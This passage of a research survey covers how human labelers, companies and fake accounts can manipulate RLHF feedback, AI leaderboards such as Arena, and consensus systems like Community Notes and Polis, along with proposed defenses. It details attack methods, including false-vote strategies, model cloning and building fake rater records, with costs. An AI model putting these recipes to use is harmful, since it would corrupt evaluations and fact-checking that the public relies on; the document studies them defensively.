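which is lowest when q equals p. Hao and Duan contrast this with a cruder rule that gives a weight of 1 to reports within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 to those within 0.5, and 0 to the rest. The table shows how a driver who believes the probability is 0.6 would fare.

| Report | Expected weight, cruder rule | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.3 | 0.24 |
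| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

The cruder rule rewards exaggeration, and so does a standard method called Hedge, which shrinks weights exponentially with the squared error. Methods that score workers by their agreement with one another encourage them to follow the majority. Taking the median of the reports avoids both problems, but it never identifies which workers are accurate.

After T rounds with N workers, the total squared error of the weighted average exceeds that of the best single worker by at most 3√(T ln N / 2). With 50 workers, that limit averages about 0.19 per round after 500 rounds and 0.02 after 50,000. In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate worker's share of the total weight rose from 20% to over 90% within 500 rounds. Hao and Duan also trained GPT-2, an early language model, to judge whether radio channels were in use, with recorded radio measurements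 in place of workers' opinions.

The method works only for questions whose answers the developer can check later, which excludes whether an answer is kind or a political argument is fair. It also assumes that labelers want influence or pay, not particular answers from the model. A labeler with a political aim could answer factual questions honestly to increase the weight given to their feedback, then use that weight on the few questions they care about.

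The assumption fits paid workers better. Hao and Duan cite evidence that a substantial number of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, gave false answers to screening questions to get better-paid work.

### Limiting how often a group gets its way

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit how often a group can get a model to give the group's favorite answer. The model answers partly at random and is meant to give each answer roughly in proportion to the share of labelers who like it best.

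A developer who sees only anonymous comparisons can't observe what share of labelers favors each answer, but can put an upper limit on it. Labelers whose favorite is answer a will choose it over every other answer, so their share can't exceed a's lowest head-to-head win rate. Kim and colleagues give each answer a probability proportional to its upper limit. In the five-labeler example, three people rank the answers a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a.

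| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result, all honest | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Probability, all honest | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Worst result, one of the three falsely prefers c to b | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Probability after this lie | 50% | 33% | 17% |

When labelers are honest, the probabilities exactly match their first choices. The lie that helped *a* under the Borda count now hurts *a*, because it makes *c* appear to have some supporters, and part of the probability *c* gains comes from *a*.

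Other lies can still work. Kim and colleagues prove that a group making up a share w of the labelers can't raise the probability of its favorite answer above (w + 1)/2. This guarantee is fairly weak, since the limit for a group of 20% is 60%. The researchers acknowledge that it also doesn't remove an individual's reason to lie. But RLHF that always gives the highest-scoring answer has no comparable limit, and in some cases a minority can get its favorite answer every time.

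A model trained this way won't always give an answer that beats every other one head to head. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can always do so while also giving every group's favorite some chance. Their method includes a setting that moves it toward the majority's choice, and at the extreme it becomes Minimax. Proportionality is also a safety risk, because a dangerous answer gets some probability if it is some labelers' favorite. A developer would have to exclude such answers beforehand.

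Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They simulated lies by one group at a time and measured how much the lies raised the probability of the group's favorite film. The average increase was 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and less than 0.1 points under one setting of the new method. At the most proportional setting, viewers preferred the recommended film to a random one 60% of the time, compared with 78% under RLHF. The researchers also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and measured the quality and proportionality of its answers, but not its resistance to manipulation.

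### Voting on each question separately

Wojtowicz and colleagues study a model that chooses between two answers to each question. They describe the model by its impact, a list of how much more of each feature its choices provide, on average, than random choices would. A person's benefit from the model is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the weight the person gives that feature. Each person therefore benefits equally from two models with the same impact, even if the models answer some questions differently.

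A training method is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person their favorite impact from a menu determined by other people's reports. Lying is pointless because a person's own report can't add anything to their menu. Such methods are hard to design because a single impact has to be everyone's favorite from their own menu, and nobody has an explicit list of all the methods that achieve this.

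Wojtowicz and colleagues identify one large family of methods, called voting by issues, in which labelers can't gain by misreporting their preferences. Labelers vote on each question separately, and an extra vote for an answer never makes the model less likely to give it. Exaggerating doesn't help, because the method counts only which answer a labeler prefers. Labelers also can't gain by giving up one question to win another, because their overall benefit is the average of their benefits across questions.

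Following the majority and following a random labeler both belong to this family. In the five-labeler example, if the model faces each pair of answers equally often, its chances of giving each answer are:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 10/15 | 5/15 | 0 |
| Follow a random labeler | 6/15 | 7/15 | 2/15 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match the impact of either method, or come as close as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each labeler.

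Voting by issues avoids the impossibility result because each question has only two answers and the method can settle each one independently. This independence plays the same role as the box in the median method. A language model writing free text can give far more than two answers, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply.

Majority voting also ignores how much people care, and would drop the Pell Grant. Wojtowicz and colleagues offer other methods that guarantee everyone a minimum level of benefit. One of these maximizes the benefit of the worst-off person. MaxMin-RLHF has the same aim, and Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that labelers can manipulate it.

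### Learning from choices that have consequences

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations with Twitter users. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) uses Tay to show how people can exploit a system when they know it is learning from them. The paper proposes that systems learn from actions that also affect the people who take them.

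In their setup, people first do some work that benefits them directly. An AI system watches, infers what they want and then acts on behalf of the whole group. Each person tries to maximize

β × (benefit from their own action) + (expected benefit from the system's action),

where β measures how much their own action matters to them compared with the system's. If β is large enough, honesty is always best. Suppose each person takes a single action, and benefits are whole numbers from 0 to M. Acting against their own preferences costs a person at least β, and the system's response can add at most M, so lying never pays when β is greater than M.

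A smaller β also helps. Suppose three people choose among three options by plurality vote, with ties broken at random. One voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Of the other two, one votes for this voter's second choice and the other for the third. If the first voter votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to them on average. If they vote for their second choice instead, it wins, and they get 0.4.

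Now suppose each voter also personally receives whatever option they vote for, so β is 1. An honest vote is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and the false vote 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the voter is better off being honest. Fickinger and colleagues considered every way of dividing one unit of value among the three options. With no personal consequences, a voter could sometimes gain by lying in one third of these cases. With β equal to 1, the share fell to one ninth.

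Comparing a chatbot's answers has almost no direct consequences for a labeler. Feedback has more direct consequences for people who use a model in their own work, since a programmer who accepts bad code has to fix it. But that extra work is unlikely to deter somebody who wants to change what the model tells millions of other people.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Main requirement | Guarantee | Main cost | Evidence beyond proofs |
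|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic median | The developer can adjust each feature independently | Gain from lying shrinks with more comparisons | Can ignore a minority's strong preferences | None |
| Payments | People value outcomes in money, and their consistency is known | Gain from lying shrinks with more comparisons | Charges people for influence; open to collusion | Simulated electricity market |
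| Reweighting workers | The developer can check answers later | Honest reports earn the most weight | Can't handle matters of opinion | Simulated workers; GPT-2 with radio data |
| Population-proportional alignment | The model can answer at random | A group with share w gets its favorite at most (w + 1)/2 of the time | Doesn't always follow the majority | Simulated lies using real film rankings |
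| Voting by issues | Each question has two answers | No gain from lying | Ignores strength of preference | Calculations from recorded human choices |
| Costly demonstrations | People's actions affect themselves enough | No gain from lying above a threshold | Excludes feedback that costs nothing to give | Small simulated world, used to test manipulation |

None of these papers describes a trial with labelers who had a reason to lie, or a deployed model trained with one of these methods. The film rankings and other recorded choices came from real people, but those people weren't responding to these methods, so the data can't show whether the methods would make anyone more honest.

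A trial would also have to test whether labelers recognize that honesty is in their interest. In the matching experiments, many people ranked their options dishonestly even when lying could not help them.

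## Rigging leaderboards that rank AI models by votes

The labelers who help train a model may not care how it behaves afterwards, but the company that built it cares a great deal how it ranks against competitors. The best-known public ranking, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), also relies on people comparing pairs of answers. In each comparison, which Arena calls a battle, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena then reveals the models' names.

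Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes and ranks the models by score. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their battles. Gaps near the top are much smaller. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, which implies a gap of about 56 points, or roughly three points per place. A small change in score can therefore move a model several places. The paper also cites evidence that consumers, investors and technology companies treat these rankings as a credible sign of quality, which gives companies a financial reason to improve their position.

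### How a vote on two models can move a third

When every pair of models has received the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry scores rank the models by total wins, as the Borda count would.

| Battle | Honest votes | After five false votes |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 48–52 | 48–52 |
| A against C | 60–40 | 60–40 |
| B against C | 60–40 | 55–45 |
| **Total wins** | **A 108, B 112, C 80** | **A 108, B 107, C 85** |

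B leads if everyone votes honestly. If five people who prefer B's answers vote for C over B, A takes the lead, although no votes involving A have changed. The voter who reported a, c, b in the five-voter election used the same trick.

To do this on a leaderboard, a manipulator has to know which models wrote the two answers. Several studies have found that software can often recognize a model from its text.

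Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated a manipulator who votes only when the target model appears. They used about 1.7 million stored votes and assumed the site had no defenses. Moving a model ranked second through fifth up one place took between 322 and 1,236 votes, depending on the model. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, but the manipulator had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast them because the target rarely appeared.

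Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that a manipulator can raise a target model's ranking by voting even in battles where it doesn't appear. The site had more than 190 models at the time, so each took part in only about 1% of battles, and a manipulator who waited for the target could not use the rest. Their manipulator instead votes in every battle for whichever result helps the target most. In a simulation with 129 models, 20,000 such votes raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four places for a manipulator who acted only when the target appeared. The target rose five or six places even when it never appeared.

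Those figures are for a manipulator who always knows which models are competing. Min and colleagues also ran a smaller simulation, with 25 models, in which software had to identify the competing models. The average gain was three to five places, depending on how much voting data the manipulator had.

### How far a model can rise

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, studied a wider range of methods. They used a public dataset of more than 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models to test how far they could raise each model on the leaderboard. They limited themselves to 10,000 false votes or extra prompts, about 10% of the total, and ten added models.

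| Method | Largest rise | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| False votes, recalculating the scores each time | 20 places | 23 models rose more than ten places; 8 reached the top five |
| False votes, following a simple rule | 15 places | 21 models rose more than ten places; 15 reached the top five |
| Adding copies of another model | 15 places | Most gains were between one and seven places |
| Choosing favorable prompts | 15 places | As few as 500 prompts could change a model's rank |
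| Adding copies, then choosing prompts | 45 places | 9 models rose more than ten places |

The simple rule for casting false votes is to choose the target whenever it appears and otherwise choose the weaker model. This rule needs almost no computation, and it moved more models into the top five than the computation-heavy method, which picks the best vote at each step. Picking the best vote at each step does not guarantee the best result after 10,000 votes.

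Raising a model two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 false votes. Models were easiest to raise when several others scored slightly higher, because a small gain could then move them past the whole group.

But ten percent of the votes on LMArena's text leaderboard, which has more than five million, would be over 500,000. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed to raise a model by a given amount grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. The specialized leaderboards, such as those for coding and search, have about as many votes as the dataset in the study, so they are much easier targets.

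### Making false votes expensive

Huang and colleagues estimated that their attack would cost about $440 on a site without defenses, nearly all of it to build the software that recognizes the target model. A site can raise that cost by requiring people to log in and limiting each account's activity, so that a manipulator needs more accounts. It can also make each action more expensive by using CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to stop bots, or by refusing previously used prompts.

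They estimate that preparing a new prompt costs about $2.20. Moving a model from fifth place to first would then cost about $6,900 more if the site checks only the prompts that lead to votes, and about $450,000 more if it checks every prompt. The limits do less to stop a manipulator who can benefit from every battle, as in the simulations by Min and colleagues, because that person needs far fewer prompts for the same gain.

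Huang and colleagues worked with Chatbot Arena's developers, who already had bot protection, limits on activity and checks for malicious users, and were adding logins and CAPTCHAs. One drawback of logins is that people may use the site differently when they aren't anonymous.

A leaderboard site can look for malicious users by checking for unusual voting patterns. Somebody who always supports one model and votes at random in other battles stands out, but is much harder to spot if they follow the public ranking in those other battles. The site could publish slightly inaccurate scores and look for voters who follow the errors, but then everybody else would see a less accurate leaderboard.

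Another option is to discard surprising votes. Min and colleagues tested a filter that ignored any vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning. Their manipulator still raised the target model by six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. Such a filter also discards honest votes, because a model with a 70% chance of winning should lose three battles in ten.

### Adding one model to help another

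Strategic nomination requires no false votes. Suppose A, B and C have again met 100 times each, with these results:

| Battle | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 40–60 |
| A against C | 70–30 |
| B against C | 55–45 |

B leads with 115 wins, ahead of A with 110 and C with 75. Someone then adds an exact copy of C, which loses to A by 70 to 30 and to B by 55 to 45, and draws 50–50 with the original. A gains 70 wins and B only 55, so A moves ahead by 180 to 170, even though people still prefer B's answers to A's by 60 to 40.

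The trick works because A does unusually well against C. If a single score per model explained every result, B would beat C more often than A does, and copies of C would extend B's lead. A manipulator therefore has to find a model that the target beats more often than their scores predict.

For each target, Fleisig and colleagues searched the 55 models for the one whose copies would help the target most, then added ten copies of it. One target rose from 19th place to fourth. The search for all 55 targets took less than five minutes on one processor.

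These gains are probably larger than a manipulator could expect on a live site. The researchers gave each copy the same results as the original, but their dataset averages fewer than 70 votes per pair of models, so chance alone can easily shift a win rate by six percentage points. A search for the most helpful model to copy will therefore tend to find one that the target beat partly by luck. A real copy would collect new votes, and the target might not be as lucky in those.

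Adding models can also affect the ranking when nobody intends it. Fleisig and colleagues found that including or excluding one family of models, such as Claude, could move an unrelated model by up to four places. Removing the same number of battles at random reproduced some, but not all, of this movement.

The simplest defense is to restrict who can enter models and how many they can enter. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, admits only "first-party foundation models". The April 30, 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, does not include this condition. The restriction should make it hard for a company to enter ten copies of a competitor's model, but the company could still enter weak models of its own that happen to do well against the right rival.

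Fleisig and colleagues also tested a change to the scoring, based on the voting systems of two Pacific island countries. Kiribati uses the Borda count for some elections, and researchers have documented that strategic voting and nomination are effective there. Nauru gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on, and the same strategies seem far less effective there.

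For the leaderboard, the researchers first ranked the models by their head-to-head results, then gave less weight to wins by lower-ranked models. In the version they preferred, a win by the top model counts as 1 and a win by the tenth-ranked model counts as 0.325. This reduced the largest gain from strategic nomination from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Nauru's weights, which fall more steeply, raised the average gain to 4.39 places.

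### Choosing the questions

A model's supporters can also raise its rank by asking about things it does well, which Fleisig and colleagues call strategic prompting. If the model is better than its competitors in Hungarian, for example, they can write all their prompts in Hungarian. They don't need to know which model wrote which answer. Every vote is sincere, so this isn't manipulation in the strict sense, but it changes which prompts the ranking is based on.

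In a simulation, Hungarian prompts raised the model Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th, Croatian prompts raised a small Llama model from 38th to 23rd, and Scots prompts raised a Phi model from 46th to 32nd.

Some of this may be luck too. The researchers made the extra battles by copying existing ones, and they considered any language with at least 20 battles. If a model won most of its few battles in a language by chance, copying them thousands of times would turn that luck into a large advantage. Gains tended to be larger when the model's best language had fewer battles. But the researchers still raised models by up to 14 places when they sorted prompts not by language but by whether they involved mathematics, creativity, complexity or specialist knowledge. Those categories are much broader than Scots, so small samples probably don't explain the whole effect.

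The 45-place gain came from adding ten copies of a helpful model and then choosing prompts. This is an extreme case, and both steps reuse stored results in ways that can magnify the effect of chance.

To counter strategic prompting, Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that submitting many Hungarian prompts could not change Hungarian's share of the result. But if a language with 20 votes counts as much as English, a manipulator needs only a few votes to control that language's share. A site would have to set a minimum group size or weight groups by how often people normally ask such questions. The researchers also propose a scoring formula in which each additional similar prompt counts for less, but they have not tested it.

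### Entering the same model twice

A company can also enter several copies of its own model and hope that one gets lucky. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery ticket effect. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one company enters five copies instead, it has 5 of the 14 models in the contest, and its chance rises to about 36%.

This kind of cloning works even if Bradley–Terry scores describe voters perfectly, unlike strategic nomination, which takes advantage of uneven matchups. It works because the number of votes is limited, so identical models can end up with different scores. Hays and colleagues proved that if a company's model has a realistic but uncertain chance of topping a leaderboard that matters to the company, entering another copy benefits the company, provided there are enough models and votes. The extra copy also changes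 the competition for every other model, but they showed that this effect becomes small as votes accumulate.

They then ran simulations based on Arena's scores of January 1, 2026. With one extra copy, some models gained seven or more places, counting whichever of the two ranked higher. The gains were larger on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried this on the real site in March 2025. They entered two identical copies of a model called Aya Vision 8B without telling the organizers that the models were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

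Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank to remove the advantage. Each company must rank its own models in advance. The site then lowers each model's score to the lowest score among that model and those the company ranked above it. Here is how the rule would treat the two copies of Aya Vision:

| Copy the company ranked first | Its score | Final score of the other copy |
|---|---|---|
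| The one that gets 1,069 | 1,069 | 1,052 |
| The one that gets 1,052 | 1,052 | 1,052 |

The company's best score always belongs to the copy it ranked first. Since the company cannot know which copy will be lucky, the second copy gives it almost no advantage. The site doesn't have to identify copies, which would be difficult if companies disguised them with small changes.

The rule works less well if a company doesn't know which of its models is best, because a wrong ranking can pull down a good model's score. A company may also rank its models dishonestly. If its stronger model is closed and its weaker one is open, but it has a chance of winning only among open models, it will rank the open model first so that an unlucky score for the closed one can't pull it down. Hays and colleagues offer one version that ignores the company's ranking once there are enough votes to separate two models,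 and another that applies the rule within each leaderboard. All versions depend on the site knowing which company owns each model, so a company that could enter copies under another name would get around them.

### The dispute over private testing

Companies can also test models on Arena anonymously before release. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models that Meta tested in the period before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the vision leaderboard. If a company tests many versions and publishes only the best score, luck will tend to make that score too high. The researchers argued that Arena had let a few large companies do this without making the practice clear to others.

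Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, and disclosed this. Arena replied that its testing rules had been public since March 2024, that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025.

The two sides also disagreed about how much a company could gain. In one place, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but in another it reports about 50 points from 20 versions. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

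At the spacing that Hays and colleagues reported in 2026, even 11 points would move a model nearly four places near the top. Arena pointed out that the margins of error for the two copies of Aya Vision overlapped, so their scores gave no evidence of a difference in quality. But a company that can choose between two scores can still benefit from a random difference between them. According to Hays and colleagues, Arena did not allow ties, so that difference in score becomes a difference in rank.

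New votes can correct a lucky score, but a company still gains by choosing a version that Arena's visitors really prefer. Arena considers this good because it thinks a benchmark should help companies find their best model. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know how a model performs elsewhere. The blogger Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response avoided the main issue, which was that companies could pick their best result and hide the others.

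Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data. When the researchers trained a model with more Arena data, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The researchers had cited a 98.6% correlation between that test and Chatbot Arena, but a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that training that raises a model's score on one would raise it as much on the other.

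Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting how many private versions a company can test, for example to three at a time. Under its current policy, Arena still lets companies test several versions, with no fixed limit, and shares the results with them privately. It marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release, which addresses scores that were high by luck but doesn't make the hidden results public.

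### Rigging on the live site

Because the simulations of false votes rely on stored votes, they cannot test whether Arena would notice the manipulation, how quickly it would respond, or whether a manipulator could keep recognizing models as companies release new ones. Fleisig and colleagues did not try their methods on the live site, for ethical reasons, and their main results for false votes assume that the manipulator can identify the models.

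None of these studies documents anyone rigging votes on the live site to promote a model. In a note in the paper by Huang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena said in January 2025 that it was not aware of any attempt. That is weak evidence, because an organizer only knows about the attempts it detects, and the most careful manipulators would look like ordinary voters. Outsiders would also find it hard to check. In 2025 LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the models' identities, but detecting a rigged vote usually requires knowing the same person's other votes.

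Meta gamed the leaderboard by other means in April 2025. Its entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was a version of Maverick customized to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the publicly released version of Maverick to the leaderboard.

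Arena now requires companies that want a score before release to confirm in writing that they will release the same model they tested. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The rule would catch another substitution like Meta's, but a company can still customize a model for Arena's voters as long as it releases that same model to everyone.

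## Gaming systems that reward agreement across opposing groups

A manipulator with enough false votes can push almost any model up a leaderboard. Agreement scoring tries to prevent this by requiring support from people who usually disagree, not just a large number of votes.

The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note publicly only if its supporters hold different viewpoints. Twitter, as X was then called, said in 2022 that the rule would counteract engagement-based rankings' tendency to spread divisive content. Meta now uses a system with the same core method.

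A rule that rewards agreement across opposing groups should be harder to rig than a majority vote. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) points out that extra accounts alone cannot fake agreement, because they also have to pass for people on opposing sides.

### How Community Notes scores a note

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The algorithm predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

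μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

μ is a general constant, and iᵤ is the rater's term, which is high for people who rate generously. The note's term, iₙ, measures how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint. fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a line that usually corresponds to political orientation, and their product is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side.

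The algorithm learns all these numbers from the ratings. It chooses the values that minimize the sum, over all ratings, of

(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15(μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03(fᵤ² + fₙ²).

A note appears publicly only if its own term is above 0.40 and its position is between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

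The penalties of 0.15 and 0.03 make it cheaper to explain support by a shared position than by the note's own term. Suppose that raters stand at 0.5 or −0.5, and that the constant and each rater's term add up to 0.3. If we hold these numbers fixed, the formula gives:

| Ratings | Note's position | Note's own term |
|---|---|---|
| 100 raters at 0.5, all "helpful" | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| 50 at 0.5 "helpful", 50 at −0.5 "not helpful" | 0.89 | 0.17 |
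| 50 at 0.5 and 50 at −0.5, all "helpful" | 0 | 0.61 |

Only the note with support from both sides passes. Ten thousand supporters at 0.5 would still give an own term of 0.29. X's software applies the penalties slightly differently, so they matter less for notes with many ratings, but the own term would still only approach 0.31.

Selvam and colleagues found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's own term. Suppose 100 raters at 0.5 support a note, and four raters at 1 then call it unhelpful. The supporters' shared position now explains their support less well, because people further out on the same side dislike the note. The algorithm therefore attributes more of the support to the note itself, and the note's own term rises from 0.29 to 0.42. X would still not show this note, because a separate check requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side.

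### How Polis scores a comment

Polis is an online platform where people vote on each other's short comments about a policy question. It sorts them into opinion groups, which the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes as sets of participants who tend to agree with each other. For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a member will agree with a comment as

(number who agree + 1) / (number who vote + 2).

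It then multiplies the groups' estimates to get what the Computational Democracy Project calls group-informed consensus. The added 1 and 2 give a group with no votes an estimate of one half.

Suppose 79 of 98 people in one group agree with a comment, and 19 of 98 in another. The table shows what happens if a manipulator adds 100 fake members who all agree with the comment.

| Where the false members are | First group | Second group | Score |
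|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| In the first group | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| In the second group | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

In Polis, these 100 votes triple the comment's score if they appear to come from its opponents and barely change it if they appear to come from its supporters. They would change a simple count by the same amount in either case.

The manipulator can't assign the accounts to the second group, because Polis would recompute the groups from everyone's votes. The accounts would have to vote like that group on other comments too. If they formed a third group instead, the score would stay at 0.16. But if the software put all the false accounts in one group and all the real people in the other, the disagreement between the two original groups would no longer count. The score would be about 0.50, because half the real people agree with the comment.

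Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) report that the Polis platform discourages trolling. That doesn't show it can resist manipulation by accounts that imitate an opinion group, since these would behave just like ordinary participants.

### Building a record and then spending it

On X, the algorithm infers a rater's position from past ratings. A manipulator can therefore make an account appear to belong to the other side by rating the way that side does.

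Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes for X, describe an attack in two phases. In the first phase, the manipulator gives each account a target position on the line. The account then rates existing notes, choosing the rating closest to the one the formula predicts for a person at that position. In the second phase, once the accounts are spread along the line, they all rate the target note "helpful". The algorithm treats their support as agreement between people who usually disagree.

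X publishes its ratings after a 48-hour delay, so the manipulator has to guess a new note's position. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict it from the note's text. In a simulation based on X's data up to January 2025, they had 100 fake accounts rate 100 notes each. The accounts ended up at positions between −0.4 and 0.4.

The researchers then estimated how many more ratings it would take to push recent notes over the 0.40 threshold. The table shows the share of notes for which fewer than ten false ratings would be enough.

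| Note's own term before the attack | False accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | False accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 7.0% figure is a better guide to what the attack achieved than the 10.7% the paper emphasizes, which requires more extreme positions than the simulated accounts reached. None of the worst notes, those with an own term below −0.05, were this easy to promote.

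Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note costs $30.50, which covers a month's phone service for ten accounts at $3 each and ten ratings at five cents each. This excludes the ratings the accounts need to build a record, which would add $50 if each account rated 100 notes at the same price. The attack would still be cheap, although these estimates cover only the core formula and not X's other defenses.

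### Blocking a note

Hiding a note is easier, because the note needs support from both sides and a manipulator only has to reduce its support on one. When 50 raters on each side supported the note in the first table, its own term was 0.61. If 25 of those 100 had rated it unhelpful instead, that term would have been 0.39, just below the threshold. Most notes fail to earn "helpful" status even without interference. In the January 2025 data, only 7.9% had it, and 88.1% still needed more ratings.

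Because Polis multiplies a comment's estimated support across groups, a hostile group can also block a comment. A comment with estimated support of 0.80 in each of two groups has a score of 0.64. If 18 false accounts managed to form a third group and all disagreed with the comment, its estimated support in that group would be 0.05 and its score would fall to 0.03.

Truong and colleagues ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some of the raters coordinated to reject helpful notes that leaned one way. Once these raters made up about 20% of the total, the algorithm published none of the notes they targeted, while notes that leaned the other way were unaffected. Between 5% and 19% of raters was enough to block 90% of the targeted notes, depending on how polarized the honest raters were and which notes they tended to rate.

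Raters who rejected helpful notes of every kind needed no coordination and did even more damage. When they made up about 12% of raters, the algorithm published no helpful notes. X's filter removes raters whose ratings match the final verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. But once there are enough bad raters to change the verdicts, their ratings match those verdicts and the filter no longer removes them.

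These percentages may overstate how many people a real campaign would need. The simulation spread the bad raters' effort over many notes, while a real group can concentrate on one. Notes in the January 2025 data had about 70 ratings on average, so fewer than 20 accounts could supply a fifth of the ratings on a typical note.

CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) offers some evidence of real attempts to game note ratings. It reports that the owner of Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, posted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy on X. A note correcting the claim reached "helpful" status within about three hours. The channel then asked subscribers to rate the note "not helpful", and about 24 hours later it lost that status. The timing suggests that the appeal worked but doesn't prove it, because a note also attracts more ratings from ordinary contributors once it is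 public. CJR found at least 20 other such appeals by Shadow of Ezra and another channel.

A few people can also have a large influence without any campaign. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* that about 20% of raters supplied 80% of the ratings of Community Notes on X, and that the most active raters were the most politically polarized. When they reran the algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of 152,565 public notes lost their status.

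That is 3% of the notes, a large effect for ten people out of about 1.3 million. But it doesn't show that those ten manipulated anything, since a note near the threshold can also lose its status when it loses an honest supporter. The researchers also allowed old notes to change status, whereas X normally locks a note's status after two weeks.

### What X does to stop manipulation

X adds several checks to the formula:

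| Safeguard | How it works | Effect on manipulators |
|---|---|---|
| Rater helpfulness filter | Removes raters who often disagree with the final verdict | Failed in simulations when about 12% of raters were bad |
| Correlated rater detection | Searches for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings | Makes it risky to reuse the same accounts |
| Rater engagement check | Recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters | Can exclude accounts that manipulators use heavily |
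| Minimum support from each side | Requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side | Adds little, because the false accounts already cover both sides |
| Population sample filtering | Recalculates scores using only ratings that X requested | Could require 100 times as many accounts |

Population sample filtering is the newest of these, and X introduced it in response to the work by Selvam and colleagues. Contributors can still rate any note they like, but X also asks a sample of them for ratings. X doesn't show a note if its score from the sample differs too much from its overall score. A manipulator therefore needs enough accounts that some end up in the sample. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, the cost of the $30.50 attack would rise to about $3,000. This figure is calculated from the cost model rather than measured on X after the change.

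The engagement check, the minimum support rule and population sampling all hold notes back. They can stop a manipulator from promoting a bad note, but they don't help a good note that a minority has voted down. For protection against blocking, X has to rely on the two safeguards that can discard ratings. Selvam and colleagues also warn that some defenses, such as a higher threshold, would slow the publication of good notes.

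### When AI programs write the notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes while people do all the rating. X now does this. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), AI writers have helped increase the number of notes X shows publicly by 86.0%. Most of their successful notes are on posts where no person had proposed a note.

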